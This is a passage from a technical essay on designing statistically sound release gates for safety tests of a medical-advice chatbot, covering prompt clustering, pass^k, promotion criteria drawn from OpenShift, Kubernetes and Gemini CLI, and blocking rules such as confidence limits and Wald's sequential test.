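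The prompts may also resemble one another. If ten of the 30 are rewordings of the same antidepressant message, they will tend to pass or fail together. Miller grouped related questions into clusters and recalculated the standard errors for three public benchmarks. The standard error rose by 10% on one reading test and roughly tripled on another, which has many questions about each passage.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect directly, using a small mathematics model and problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of the score on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem had its own template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates. In the second case, an ordinary 95% interval, which ignores the templates, contained the true score only 51% of the time. The correlation ρ was 0.74 for problems from the same template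 but only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software repository. Neither figure comes from a safety test, so a team can't just use either one, but it can estimate its own ρ from earlier results on the same suite. Qiu found that this worked well for single-attempt scores. Rewordings of one message probably resemble problems from one template more than tasks from one repository.

A pooled rate also hides how failures are spread across prompts, and correcting the standard error doesn't fix this. A 5% rate could mean that every prompt fails one time in twenty, or that three of the 30 prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail. In the second case, the model has a specific fault, perhaps with insulin doses, that somebody should investigate. The pooled rate also depends on what else is in the suite. Adding 30 easy prompts that never fail would halve it to 2.5% without any change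 in the model.

For a safety gate, the failure rates for individual cases therefore matter more than the pooled rate, but measuring them takes many more trials. Showing that each of the 30 prompts fails less than 1% of the time would take 299 trials without a failure on each, or 8,970 in all. A team will probably have to run 299 trials only on the few cases where a single failure would do serious harm, and accept a looser limit on the rest.

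### The chance that every trial passes

A failure rate is the chance of failure in one conversation, but people use a chatbot many times. For products that must behave consistently, Anthropic recommends *pass^k*, the probability that all *k* trials of a task succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has a pass^3 of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. *Pass@k*, by contrast, is the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. It suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts, but as a safety measure it would hide failures, as retrying a failed test does.

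A gate that blocks a candidate after any failure in *k* trials passes it with probability pass^*k*. If the candidate fails 1% of the time, pass^20 is 82% and pass^100 is 37%. Adding trials therefore makes the rule stricter, even if the team didn't intend that. The team should choose *k* based on the failure rate it wants to detect, not just on how much compute it has left.

Small errors in the failure rate also become large errors in pass^*k*. The Wilson interval for 3 failures in 200 ran from 0.5% to 4.3%. The chance of 100 clean conversations is 60% at the lower end and about 1% at the upper end. Reporting pass^100 as a single number from 200 trials therefore greatly overstates the precision of the estimate.

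A pooled rate also gives the wrong pass^*k* when the prompts differ. The medication suite with three bad prompts had an average pass rate of 95%, which gives a pass^10 of 0.95^10, or 60%. But 27 of the 30 prompts never failed, so if the measured rates are right, the average pass^10 across prompts is 90%. The pooled figure is too low because it treats the failures as spread evenly over all 30 prompts, when they all came from three. The team should calculate pass^*k* for each prompt and then average the results.

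### An experiment with up to 100 repeats per prompt

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, a February 2026 paper by Keita Broadwater, compares running each prompt a few times with running it many times. Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on about 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark of risky requests, using five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. In the first round, each model answered each prompt three times at temperature 0. In the second, it answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. GPT-4o mini graded the replies.

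In the first round, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 0.978, which makes them look almost equally safe. In the second round, at temperature 0, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of runs and Gemma in 19.5%. How different they look depends on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies only | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Also replies that don't clearly refuse | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
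| Also incoherent replies | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were gibberish, which is a fault but not the kind a safety gate is meant to catch. Most of Gemma's were replies that didn't explicitly refuse, and under the grader's instructions these include even safe, ethical discussions of a harmful request. The first row is probably the most useful for a decision about harm, and Gemma did about four times worse on it.

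The results don't quite support Broadwater's conclusion that a few runs per prompt can hide such differences. Repeating a prompt makes its average score more precise, but doesn't push it systematically up or down. Both rounds used the same prompts and temperature, and the scoring gave half a point for a reply that didn't clearly refuse. Applying that scoring to the second round gives about 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.88 for Gemma. Three runs per prompt should have produced similar scores, and the gap between the rounds is too large to put down to chance, so something other than the number of repeats must have differed. The study is better evidence that the two models differ than that repetition revealed the difference.

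Repeated runs can reveal prompts that fail only occasionally. For every model, the share of prompts with no failures was lower in the second round. Some drop is inevitable, since a prompt that passes three times has 97 more chances to fail, but a gate with three runs per case would let through the prompts that fail only in those later runs.

The failure rates measured at temperature 0 are also less precise than 9,000 replies per model would suggest, because each model was given only 90 prompts. If the replies to each prompt were nearly always the same, the standard error on Gemma's 19.5% would be about 4 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for 9,000 independent replies. Broadwater accounted for this when comparing temperatures by resampling whole prompts to get the error bars. Three of the models' failure rates changed little with temperature, but GPT-OSS-20B's fell from about 8% at temperature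 0 to about 3% at 0.8, so a low temperature isn't always safer.

The paper also reports that its estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt. That many runs is reasonable for failure rates of 5 to 20%, but it would be a mistake to use it as a general rule. An estimate can stay at zero through 50 runs even if the true rate is almost 6%.

### From test prompts to real users

Three failures in 200 trials suggested roughly 150 incidents a month among 10,000 users. The Wilson interval gives a range of 50 to 430, but this range accounts only for sampling error in those 200 trials. It assumes that all 10,000 users send the test message to the same version of the model with the same settings, which the test can't confirm.

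Suppose 80% of real users behave as users did in the test, and the model fails 1.5% of the time with them. The other 20% argue when the chatbot urges caution, and the model gives in to 15% of them. The overall failure rate is then 4.2%, nearly three times the test result.

Miller's method assumes that the questions are a random draw from a larger population of questions, which is rarely true of safety prompts. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. This is a good way to find faults quickly, but it selects for situations where the product has already gone wrong, so the measured failure rate may be much higher than the rate in ordinary use. It could also be too low if users run into trouble in ways that nobody has reported yet. The team can't tell whether the rate is too high or too low without knowing how the prompts relate to real conversations.

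Broadwater notes that the method doesn't cover long-term drift, users who adapt, failures that occur together or agents with memory. If a chatbot remembers last week's conversation about side effects, the user's next conversation doesn't start from the state assumed in the test.

For a better estimate, the team needs a random sample of real conversations about stopping medication, with people checking the replies. The team can collect one for the deployed version, but the candidate has no users yet. It's possible to replay the old conversations through the candidate, but only up to the first reply that differs, because the user's later messages were responses to the original reply.

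## What a test case must show before it may block

Before a test case can stop a release, a team needs to know its failure rate and confirm that the test is sound, that someone is responsible for maintaining it, and that the harm is serious enough to justify a delay.

No AI developer appears to have published numeric promotion criteria for safety cases that run on live models. Some ordinary software projects have published theirs, and the reasons behind them mostly carry over to AI, though the numbers often don't. (The medication figures in this section are illustrative.)

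### A pass condition and a grader that experts agree with

Anthropic calls a task good if two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on it. In the medication case, the reply must neither praise nor encourage the user's plan. Suppose the chatbot writes, "I'm so glad you're feeling better! Do check with your doctor before Monday." One pharmacist passes this because it sends the user to the doctor, while another fails it because a cheerful user may take in only the first sentence. It's unclear whether being glad about the recovery counts as praise for the plan, so the team has to specify that it doesn't, but that approving of the plan to stop on Monday does. If nobody settles this early, the team will argue about it on release day, when the people who want to ship have a reason to prefer the lenient reading.

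The team can measure agreement by having two experts label the same 50 replies separately. Most of a good chatbot's replies are fine, so a random sample makes agreement look better than it is. If each expert marked 2% of replies as failures at random, they would still agree on 96% of them. A sample in which about half the replies are bad or borderline is a much harder test. The team can get bad replies from an older model, or by using a system prompt that tells the chatbot to support whatever the user decides.

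Those bad replies also show that the case can fail. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for each task, a known output that passes every grader, to prove that the task can be solved. A safety case also needs a reference failure. Anthropic warns that a task is probably broken if a frontier model fails it in every one of many trials. A safety case that passes in every trial is just as suspect until someone has confirmed that the grader fails a reply that encourages the user.

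The same labelled replies can also be used to check the grader. If it catches all 59 of 59 bad replies, the team can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of bad replies. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of good replies, it must pass 299 good replies without a mistake. A team can avoid some of that labelling by having a person confirm every flagged reply before it counts. Anthropic suggests letting a model grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide. For a blocking check, a person should probably read those replies too, because treating them as passes could hide a failure.

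### Why a few clean runs are weak grounds

A new case that passes five times in a row looks ready for promotion. But if the model passes a case 90% of the time, the chance of five passes in five trials is 0.9^5, or 59%. The chance of at least 99 passes in 100 trials is only about 0.03%:

**0.9^100 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.9^99 ≈ 0.0003**

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. The same calculation for other pass rates shows how little the shorter test can distinguish:

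| Long-run pass rate | Chance of 5 out of 5 | Chance of at least 99 out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 98% | 91% |
| 99% | 95% | 74% |
| 98% | 90% | 40% |
| 95% | 77% | 4% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.03% |

A drawback of the longer test is that it rejects about a quarter of the cases that the model passes 99% of the time, and more if the grader wrongly flags good replies.

The problem gets worse when a team chooses among many cases. Suppose it has written 100 cases, and the model has a 0.5% failure rate on each of 60 and a 10% failure rate on each of the other 40. If the team promotes every case that the model passes five times in a row, about 82 qualify, including about 24 with the 10% failure rate. All 82 have a perfect record, but their true average failure rate is 3.2%. If the team ran each of them once more on the same model, it should expect two or three failures, and a gate that allowed none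 would have about a 94% chance of blocking the model used to choose the cases. If the team instead required at least 99 passes in 100 runs, about 55 cases would qualify, with only about a 1% chance that any of them had the 10% failure rate.

Cases chosen for an unusually good result tend to do worse when measured again, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The team can correct for this by setting aside the trials that made a case look promising and counting only fresh ones. It also has to limit the number of attempts. If a case succeeds in 90% of trials and an engineer reruns it whenever a set of five contains a failure, the chance of a clean set within three attempts is 93%.

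### A period as an advisory check

Running a test case as an advisory check for a period covers several candidate models and lets the team record the cause of every failure while no release depends on the result. A hundred fresh trials in one afternoon cover only one version of the model and one day's server conditions. They can't show whether the grader will misjudge the next version if its tone is warmer, or whether the test environment tends to crash on busy days.

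In OpenShift, a new job (an automated run of a set of tests) first runs on its own for at least one sprint, a planning period of a few weeks. If it passes at least 70% of the time, it can become informing, and after at least two more sprints its team may ask for it to block. The whole process takes at least nine weeks. Separately, any job that may block a release should have a flake rate below 1%. The 70% and 1% figures are presumably compatible because an informing job can fail when the product is broken, which doesn't count as a flake.

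Nine weeks of daily runs would not be enough to confirm the 1% figure for the job as a whole. Even if all 63 runs passed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 4.6%. OpenShift can now collect the data sooner by running a job as many times as the budget allows. For a live model, this would replace only part of the advisory period, because even 300 extra trials on today's candidate don't show how the test will behave on the next one.

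The Kubernetes project goes further by requiring a test job to block releases before it can block individual code changes. Ivanov (2024), in *proposal to add a kubeadm PR blocking test job for k/k*, asked whether a test that took under 20 minutes could block changes to kubeadm, a tool that sets up Kubernetes clusters. The existing tests were finding breakages only after the code had merged. Colleagues wanted the new test to report without blocking at first, partly because a code freeze was close and the test might hold up legitimate changes. Elder replied that it should block releases first. He explained that some jobs turn out to catch very little once they can block releases, and the project can leave those jobs at that stage, where they still protect releases without delaying every contributor.

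Kubernetes' *Defining a Robust Testing Strategy* now requires a job to be release-blocking before it can block a change. Even then, the project lets it block changes only if bugs frequently reach the release-blocking jobs, which means more than a few times per release.

An AI team could sensibly copy the order, because a check that runs on every prompt edit interrupts people far more often than one that runs before a release. But applying the second condition to a release gate would be a mistake, because a test case about insulin doses might catch nothing for a year and still be worth running if one missed fault could put somebody in hospital.

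The advisory period also protects engineers' trust in the gate. Red Hat's *Risk Analysis of CI Job Run Failures to Help Engineers Spot Signal* reports that developers missed or ignored failures because they didn't trust the jobs, some of which passed less than 30% of the time. But a gate can still become noisy after its tests meet the promotion criteria. In a later ticket, a Red Hat engineer found that infrastructure noise and known flakes caused a significant share of OpenShift's rejected builds, and proposed allowing more failures in the jobs that run many times in parallel.

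### An owner, a time limit and a harm worth a delay

GitLab, which makes a platform for software development, wants every test suite to have an owner because suites decay when nobody is responsible for them. OpenShift requires a team that wants an informing job to name a channel for alerts, a pass rate below which an alert is sent, and a manager to contact if the job keeps failing. The ticket that led to this rule, Benjamin's *Document policy for new informers in docs.ci*, set the limit at two weeks without recovery before the manager is contacted. Once a job can block, OpenShift expects its team to respond to a breakage within four working hours. In return, the release team watches the job and reverts changes that break it.

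When the medication case fails, its owner has to decide whether the reply is dangerous and whether the test ran properly. Few people can do both. Anthropic found it most effective to have a dedicated team own the core test infrastructure while domain experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks. So a pharmacist could own the pass condition and an engineer could own the test code, as long as one of them is the person to call when the case blocks a release.

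The run time needs a limit because people are tempted to skip a slow gate. OpenShift considers two to four hours reasonable for a job that blocks releases. Elder gives the Kubernetes limit as two hours, which he calls far too slow for checks on individual changes. Those checks have to finish within an hour, preferably 30 minutes.

Trials with a live model use up this time quickly. If a gate has 40 cases with 100 trials each, and each trial is a 30-second conversation, running 20 conversations at a time takes 100 minutes. Doubling the trials doubles the time. Running more conversations at once would help only until the provider limits the requests or the test machines start to crash.

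Someone has to decide whether a harm is worth stopping a release for, because pass rates don't measure that. OpenShift reserves blocking for jobs that "must never break", and when one does break, the team has to revert the change that caused the failure instead of patching it. OpenShift describes adding a job to its main statistical comparison of releases as "more of a business decision than an algorithmic one", and a business owner or a delegate has to approve it. Before any results come in, an AI team can ask whoever approves its releases whether they would delay a launch for this failure alone. If the answer depends on how the other results look, the case should stay advisory.

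According to OpenShift's *Add a Job to TestGrid*, one property in a configuration file, called "optional", separates blocking jobs from informing ones. Because it is technically so easy to let a job block, the change needs a review with the evidence attached. Elder's request of October 2025 provided that evidence by linking to public issues that gave, for each job, the details the Kubernetes guidelines call for.

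### What AI developers have published

Under Anthropic's guidance of January 2026, capability tests with a high pass rate can "graduate" into a regression suite, but the guidance doesn't specify how high the rate must be. Anthropic says only that the regression suite itself should pass nearly 100% of the time. A capability test starts with a low pass rate and graduates when the agent has learned to do the task. Many safety cases, however, pass most of the time from the start, so a high pass rate is little evidence that they are ready to block deployment.

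A sample workflow from Anthropic blocks changes to a coding agent's instructions unless the agent passes every task in a suite of 20 to 50 real tasks, each run once. Anthropic notes that a suite of this size may use a lower pass threshold. The workflow has no advisory period. With 30 tasks that each passed 99% of the time, an unchanged agent would fail the gate about 26% of the time. Most of the checks are code, which removes most of the grader noise, but the agent's behavior still varies between runs.

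Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has the closest thing to a promotion rule for live-model tests. Its *Behavioral Evaluations & EDK Guide* sorts test cases into those that always pass, usually pass or usually fail. The cases check what the agent does, such as whether it avoids destructive commands. A new case starts in the "usually passes" class after at least three local runs, and its authors promote it once nightly results show that it is stable. A case with a 90% pass rate would pass three runs in a row 73% of the time, so promotion has to rest mainly on the nightly results. The guide doesn't specify how many nights or what pass rate would be enough. Only a warning enforces the starting class, so a contributor can still add a new case as "always passes".

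In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), two Google engineers, advise other teams not to block code changes on single runs. They prefer to run the cases in batches and track the pass rates over time. This is better advice than Anthropic's sample for any case whose result varies noticeably, but a falling pass rate won't block anything unless someone has decided how far it may fall.

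The Kubernetes criteria are also less firm than they look. Kubernetes' *release blocking jobs* describes both its thresholds and a formal process for promoting and demoting jobs as "aspirational". Ivanov wrote that the line between informing and blocking jobs had blurred in practice because nobody wanted to release a broken upgrade command.

### Cases that the model keeps failing

The main objection is that promotion favours cases the model already handles well. Suppose the chatbot gives in to 15% of users who argue when it urges caution. That case has almost no chance of reaching 99 out of 100, so it stays advisory, while the case in which the user accepts the first warning can block deployment. The gate would then pass every candidate that handled the easy conversation, however badly it handled the hard one.

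In February 2026, the Gemini CLI code change *test(evals): mark all save_memory evals as USUALLY_PASSES due to unreliability* (jerop, 2026) moved every test of the agent's memory-saving out of the "always passes" class. To reduce noise, another contributor, NTaylorMullen, downgraded a test of how the agent handles errors already in the code, but kept it as a measure of quality. A commenter on a further change (Gemini CLI, 2026) noted that the automated check ran only the "always passes" cases, so it would not catch a change that broke the others. The commenter hoped to stabilise as many tests as possible so that they could run there too.

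These downgrades were reasonable if single runs were going to block changes. For a safety gate, though, the team should find out why a case is unstable before downgrading it. If the grader is unreliable or the environment keeps crashing, the team should repair the test before promoting it. But if the test is sound and the model gives in to 15% of users, the result correctly shows a problem with the model. GitLab's rule of fixing or deleting a test that can't reliably block suits a broken test but would be dangerous here. OpenShift's practice of dropping jobs that have stayed informing for two releases would also be a poor fit, because it would hide the model's most persistent failures from the release team.

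A sound case with a high failure rate can still block if the team sets a ceiling on its failures. If the deployed version fails 15% of the time, the team should expect about 30 failures in 200 trials and could block any candidate with 41 or more. An unchanged model would reach that number only about 2% of the time, and a candidate that failed 25% of the time would reach it about 94% of the time. But a candidate that failed 20% of the time would get through slightly more than half the time. If the team reset the ceiling to match each new version, several such candidates in a row could make the model much worse. OpenShift's statistical comparison guards against this by comparing new results with the best result a test has ever had. Even with that protection, a ceiling only keeps the failure rate from rising, and still allows the chatbot to go on encouraging 15% of these users.

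The team could instead refuse to release until it has fixed the behaviour. Anthropic's sample workflow has a version of this, in which every production incident becomes a permanent test case, whatever its pass rate, and the agent has to pass it before the next change can merge. Waiting makes most sense when the product is new, because the delay keeps the fault away from users. It makes less sense when the deployed version has the same fault, because blocking the candidate would leave users with a chatbot that gives in just as often and might deny them other improvements. A deadline can also encourage a fix that only teaches the model to handle the exact messages in the test, so the team should measure the fix on messages that the people who made it haven't seen.

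The remaining option is to release anyway and record an exception. Kubernetes' *flaky tests* describes a procedure like this for removing an unreliable test from the merge checks. The responsible group gets an urgent issue scheduled for the current release, and must either fix and restore the test or confirm that another test covers the same function. An exception for a safety test case could work the same way, with a named person who accepts the risk and an end date. However, the person who signs usually wants the release to go ahead, and if the team keeps renewing the exception, the test effectively becomes an advisory check that nobody acts on.

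Kubernetes's informing jobs can also block a release, but people have to interpret the results first. Similarly, before Gemini CLI moves a preview version to its stable channel, staff check that the version's test results are in line with the usual average, according to its *Release confidence strategy*. That could catch a large drop in the unstable cases, but an average can stay level while one important case gets much worse.

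Only an absolute limit on harm, agreed before the results come in, can block a release for a fault that the deployed version already has. A ceiling is set relative to the deployed version, and an exception leaves the decision to whoever signs it, so neither establishes how much harm is too much.

### An illustrative staged policy

The illustrative policy below combines these criteria for a medical-advice chatbot. Its numbers don't come from any developer's published standard.

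| Stage | What a case needs to enter | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory pack | A written scenario and pass condition | 10 trials, and the author reads every transcript |
| Advisory check | Two experts agree on at least 48 of 50 replies, about half of them bad or borderline; the grader catches 59 of 59 bad replies; the case has a named owner | 100 trials on every candidate, with a written cause for each failure |
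| Blocking gate, ordinary harm | At least three candidates and six weeks as an advisory check; at least 99 passes in 100 fresh trials on the deployed version | The case can block |
| Blocking gate, severe harm | The same advisory period; no more than 2 failures in 628 fresh trials on the deployed version | The case can block |
| Blocking gate with a ceiling | The same advisory period and a sound test, but too many failures for the limits above | The case blocks any candidate that is clearly worse than the best earlier version |

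Before a case enters any of the last three stages, crashes must affect fewer than 1% of its trials, and the whole gate must finish within two hours. The person who approves releases must have agreed in writing that failing this case alone would justify a delay. A person confirms each failure that the grader reports, and nobody may repeat the promotion trials just because the result was disappointing. A case that narrowly misses the requirements waits for the next candidate.

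Meeting the limit for severe harm shows a failure rate below 1%, as 299 trials without a failure would, but the limit is less likely than that requirement to reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2% has about an 87% chance of meeting the limit, compared with a 55% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure.

Suppose the team counts encouraging a user to stop an antidepressant as severe, and the deployed chatbot does so in 1.5% of trials. That is about nine failures in 628 trials, so the case doesn't qualify for the severe-harm limit and gets a ceiling instead. If the ceiling blocks a candidate at 17 or more failures, it will block an unchanged model less than 2% of the time and a model that fails twice as often about 70% of the time.

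For severe harms, a ceiling lasts for two releases. By then, the team must have brought the failure rate, measured on newly written messages, within the ordinary limit for severe harm. If it hasn't, the next release needs an exception from someone outside the product team. Each exception covers one release and states the measured failure rate, how many users it is likely to affect and what the team will do to protect them in the meantime. A new product can't use a ceiling for a severe harm, because delaying it doesn't leave anyone with a worse version.

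## Choosing the rule that stops a deployment

Once a test case can block, it needs a rule that turns its trials into a verdict. The same 100 replies can pass under one rule and fail under another. To compare the rules, suppose a good model encourages the medication user in 1% of conversations, which the team accepts, and a bad model does so in 5%, which it doesn't. A false alarm then blocks the good model, and a miss passes the bad one. (These figures are illustrative, and they assume independent trials and a grader that makes no mistakes.)

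### Blocking on any failure

The strictest rule blocks deployment if even one trial fails. Suppose a chatbot tells users to take ten times their insulin dose in 0.1% of trials. With 100 trials, the chance of at least one failure, and therefore a block, is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%. If the team accepts any rate below 1%, that block is a false alarm. If the team accepts no such advice at all, the block is correct, but the rule misses the fault the other 90.5% of the time.

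The rule suits harms that are severe and hard to undo, and that a sound model should almost never cause. A team should not ship a model that gave the insulin reply, however many good replies came before it, or an agent that deleted a customer's records without permission. Encouraging someone to stop an antidepressant may be just as harmful, but a model that does it 1.5% of the time would fail a gate of 100 trials about 78% of the time. Until the team has fixed the behaviour, the candidates that pass would mostly be lucky rather than safer.

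Chrome for Developers applies the strict rule to the roughly 30 inputs at the core of a product. If any of them fails, its guidance is "Stop and fix it." The rule is easy to follow, but each input runs only once per code merge, so an input that the model fails 5% of the time will pass on 95% of merges.

The same guidance treats safety differently from quality when it combines scores. In its example, an application writes a motto and picks colours for a company's website. The motto's fit with the brand counts for 60% of a test case's score and the colours for 40%, but a toxic motto sets the score to zero. The sample code does this only for the individual test case and doesn't block the release. Over 1,000 cases, one toxic motto would lower the average score by at most 0.001. The guidance also says to require a 100% pass rate on safety, so a team that copies the code needs a separate rule that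 blocks the release if any result is toxic.

### Retrying until a trial passes

Google (2016) described an option to mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. This almost eliminates false alarms, because the good model would fail three times in a row only once in a million attempts. But, like the gate with two retries described earlier, a gate with this rule would pass a model with a 30% failure rate about 97% of the time. A model would have to fail 79% of runs for the gate to block it half the time.

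Google later warned that if the nondeterminism is in the production code, ignoring the test means ignoring a production bug. With a live model, the nondeterminism is often in the production code.

Retries inside the product can protect users. Chrome for Developers suggests building automatic checks into an application, so that it tries again when an output fails. Suppose the medication chatbot caught every bad reply and could make up to three attempts. If the underlying model failed 30% of the time, users would get a bad reply only 2.7% of the time. A gate that retries doesn't give users this protection, because they still get the first reply. A team that wants credit for retries should put them in the product and then test the whole product without further retries.

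A team can also legitimately run more trials after a borderline result, provided the earlier failures still count. Factory inspectors do this with double sampling, which SAS's *Types of Sampling Plans* describes. If the first sample gives a clear result, the inspector accepts or rejects the lot. Otherwise, the inspector takes a second sample of a size fixed in advance and decides based on the total number of defects in both. A team could run 100 trials, pass the candidate at zero or one failure and block it at five or more. With two to four failures, it would run another 100 and block the candidate if the total reached five. This plan blocks the good model about 4% of the time and passes the bad one about 5% of the time. It uses an average of 126 trials for the good model and 140 for the bad one.

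### A ceiling on the failure rate

For harms where the team can tolerate some failures, it can set a ceiling, such as 5%. It then has to decide which number to compare with the ceiling. With 100 trials, there are three obvious choices:

- Block if the estimate is above 5%, which takes six failures.
- Block unless the 95% upper confidence limit is below 5%. Two failures are enough to block.
- Block only if the 95% lower confidence limit is above 5%, which takes ten failures.

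All three enforce a "5% ceiling", but they treat the same models very differently:

| The gate blocks if | True rate 1% | 2% | 5% | 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the lower limit is above 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% | 28% |
| the estimate is above 5% | under 0.1% | 2% | 38% | 82% |
| the upper limit isn't below 5% | 26% | 60% | 96% | 99.8% |

The upper-limit rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer. It blocks a model with a 2% failure rate 60% of the time, because 100 trials are too few to show that the rate is below the ceiling, even though it is well below. The lower-limit rule shifts that burden to users by passing a model with an 8% failure rate 72% of the time. Comparing the estimate with the ceiling passes a model exactly at the ceiling 62% of the time, so this rule is less neutral than it looks.

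The choice of rule also affects how much testing the developer has reason to do. Under the upper-limit rule, a candidate needs at least 59 trials to pass, even with no failures. With 181 trials, the rule allows four failures, and its false alarms on the good model fall from 26% to 4%, while the bad model still passes no more than 5% of the time. The developer therefore gains from running more trials. Under the lower-limit rule, the developer gains from running fewer. With only ten trials, blocking would take three failures, and the model with the 8% failure rate would pass 96% of the time. The upper limit is usually the better choice for a safety gate because the developer, not the users, decides how many trials to run.

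### A comparison with the baseline

A team may not know what failure rate is acceptable but still want to avoid making the product worse. It can run the same case on the deployed version and the candidate, and block if the candidate does significantly worse. The input is now two counts instead of one, and both are uncertain. For pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of trials needed on each version is about:

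**n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of blocking a candidate that is no worse, and the 1.282 to a 90% chance of detecting the drop in pass rate. For a drop from 98% to 93%, the formula gives 8.57 × 0.0847 ÷ 0.0025, or about 290 trials per version. Detecting a drop from 98% to 97% would take about 4,200 trials per version.

*AgentAssay* uses this formula and points out that a team can reuse stored baseline trials and run new ones only for the candidate. This halves the number of trials to run, but a server change between the two sets of trials could then be mistaken for a difference between the versions. Comparing versions roughly cancels out the grader's false flags, as long as they are equally common for both.

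*AgentAssay* fails a candidate only if the observed fall is both statistically significant and at least as large as the smallest fall the team cares about. The second condition has a sensible aim, because with enough trials even a trivial difference becomes significant. But if the team sizes the test to detect a five-point fall and the true fall is exactly five points, the observed fall will be smaller than that about half the time by chance, so the gate will fail the candidate only about half the time. *AgentAssay* claims a 90% detection rate for this rule, which can't be right, because the gate can't fail a candidate more often than the second condition is met. The team could fix this by requiring an observed fall of at least, say, two points in a test sized to detect five.

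A baseline comparison can let through several small declines in a row, as can a ceiling that the team resets for every version. Chrome for Developers guards against this in its final test by requiring the candidate to meet target scores as well as beat the previous version. A safety gate can do the same by combining a baseline comparison, which catches sudden changes, with an absolute ceiling, which limits the total harm.

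### Wald's sequential test

Each of these rules, apart from retries and double sampling, fixes the number of trials in advance. That can waste money, since a candidate that fails five of its first ten trials hardly needs another 171. But a team can't just watch the results and stop when it likes them. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) calls this "peeking" and explains that it raises the error rate. Suppose a team planned 181 trials with the upper-limit rule, but checked after every trial and stopped as soon as the candidate passed. The bad model would pass about 12% of the time instead of 5%, because each check would give it another chance.

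Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s for factory quality control. After every trial, his sequential probability ratio test calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be at a bad model's failure rate than at a good model's. This likelihood ratio starts at 1. In the medication example, a failure multiplies it by 0.05 ÷ 0.01, or 5, and a clean trial multiplies it by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96. The team blocks the candidate if the ratio rises to an upper bound *A*, passes it if the ratio falls to a lower bound *B*, and otherwise runs another trial.

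The bounds follow from the errors the team will accept. Let α be the chance of a false alarm and β the chance of a miss. Any series of results that ends in a block is at least *A* times as likely from the bad model as from the good one. Adding up every such series, the chance of blocking the bad model, 1 − β, must be at least *A* × α, so *A* can't exceed (1 − β) ÷ α. By the same argument for passes, β is at most *B* × (1 − α), so *B* can't be lower than β ÷ (1 − α). Wald set the bounds at these limits:

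**block at (1 − β) ÷ α, pass at β ÷ (1 − α)**

If both error rates are 5%, the gate blocks when the ratio reaches 19 and passes when it reaches 1/19. With no failures, reaching 1/19 takes ln(19) ÷ ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95) = 71.4 trials, so the candidate passes after 72. Two failures multiply the ratio by 25, and it stays above 19 with up to six clean trials, so two failures in the first eight trials block the candidate. One failure never blocks by itself, but it takes about 39 clean trials to offset.

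| Failures so far | Block if they came within the first | Pass once the total reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 trials |
| 1 | – | 112 |
| 2 | 8 trials | 152 |
| 3 | 48 | 192 |
| 4 | 88 | 232 |

The formula is slightly approximate because a failure usually pushes the ratio past the upper bound, not exactly onto it. The actual chance of a false alarm here is about 3%, and the chance of a miss is about 5%. The table below compares the rules on the same two models. The baseline row assumes the deployed version has a 1% failure rate.

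| Rule | Trials | Blocks the good model | Passes the bad model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure blocks | 100 | 63% | 0.6% |
| Three failures in a row block | 1 to 3 | 0.0001% | 99.99% |
| Estimate above 5% blocks | 100 | 0.05% | 62% |
| Upper limit must be below 5% | 181 | 4% | 5% |
| Significantly worse than the baseline blocks | about 390 per version | 5% | 5% |
| Sequential test | average of 112 (good) or 78 (bad) | 3% | 5% |

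ISO (2006), the international standards body, gives this saving as the main reason to use sequential plans, which have the smallest average sample among plans with similar statistical properties. A team can reduce the number of trials further by accepting higher error rates. Schenkelberg, who writes about reliability engineering, uses the same pair of rates but allows a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. The test then passes a candidate after 37 clean trials and blocks it if there are two failures in the first 29. That may be enough for an advisory check, but a safety gate with this rule would let through one bad candidate in five.

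Some runs are long, which the averages don't show. A model with a failure rate of 2.5% lies between the two rates that the test compares, so the ratio tends to drift without reaching either bound. Testing it takes about 155 trials on average, and about a third of runs go past 181. Vasanthamani notes in *Statistical Quality Control* that sequential inspection could continue indefinitely, so inspectors usually end it after a reasonable number of items.

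Sequential plans also assume that failures occur randomly and independently, as BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* states, so the order of trials matters in a suite with several prompts. In the medication suite with 30 prompts, three prompts fail half the time. If the team ran all ten trials of one prompt before starting the next, the first 72 trials would cover only eight prompts. Even with the prompts in random order, those eight would have about a 38% chance of including none of the three bad ones, and the gate would then pass the candidate without testing them. The trials should therefore be in random order across the whole suite. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian method for stopping evaluations early, also requires random order and warns that a model that changes during the run can invalidate the decision to stop.

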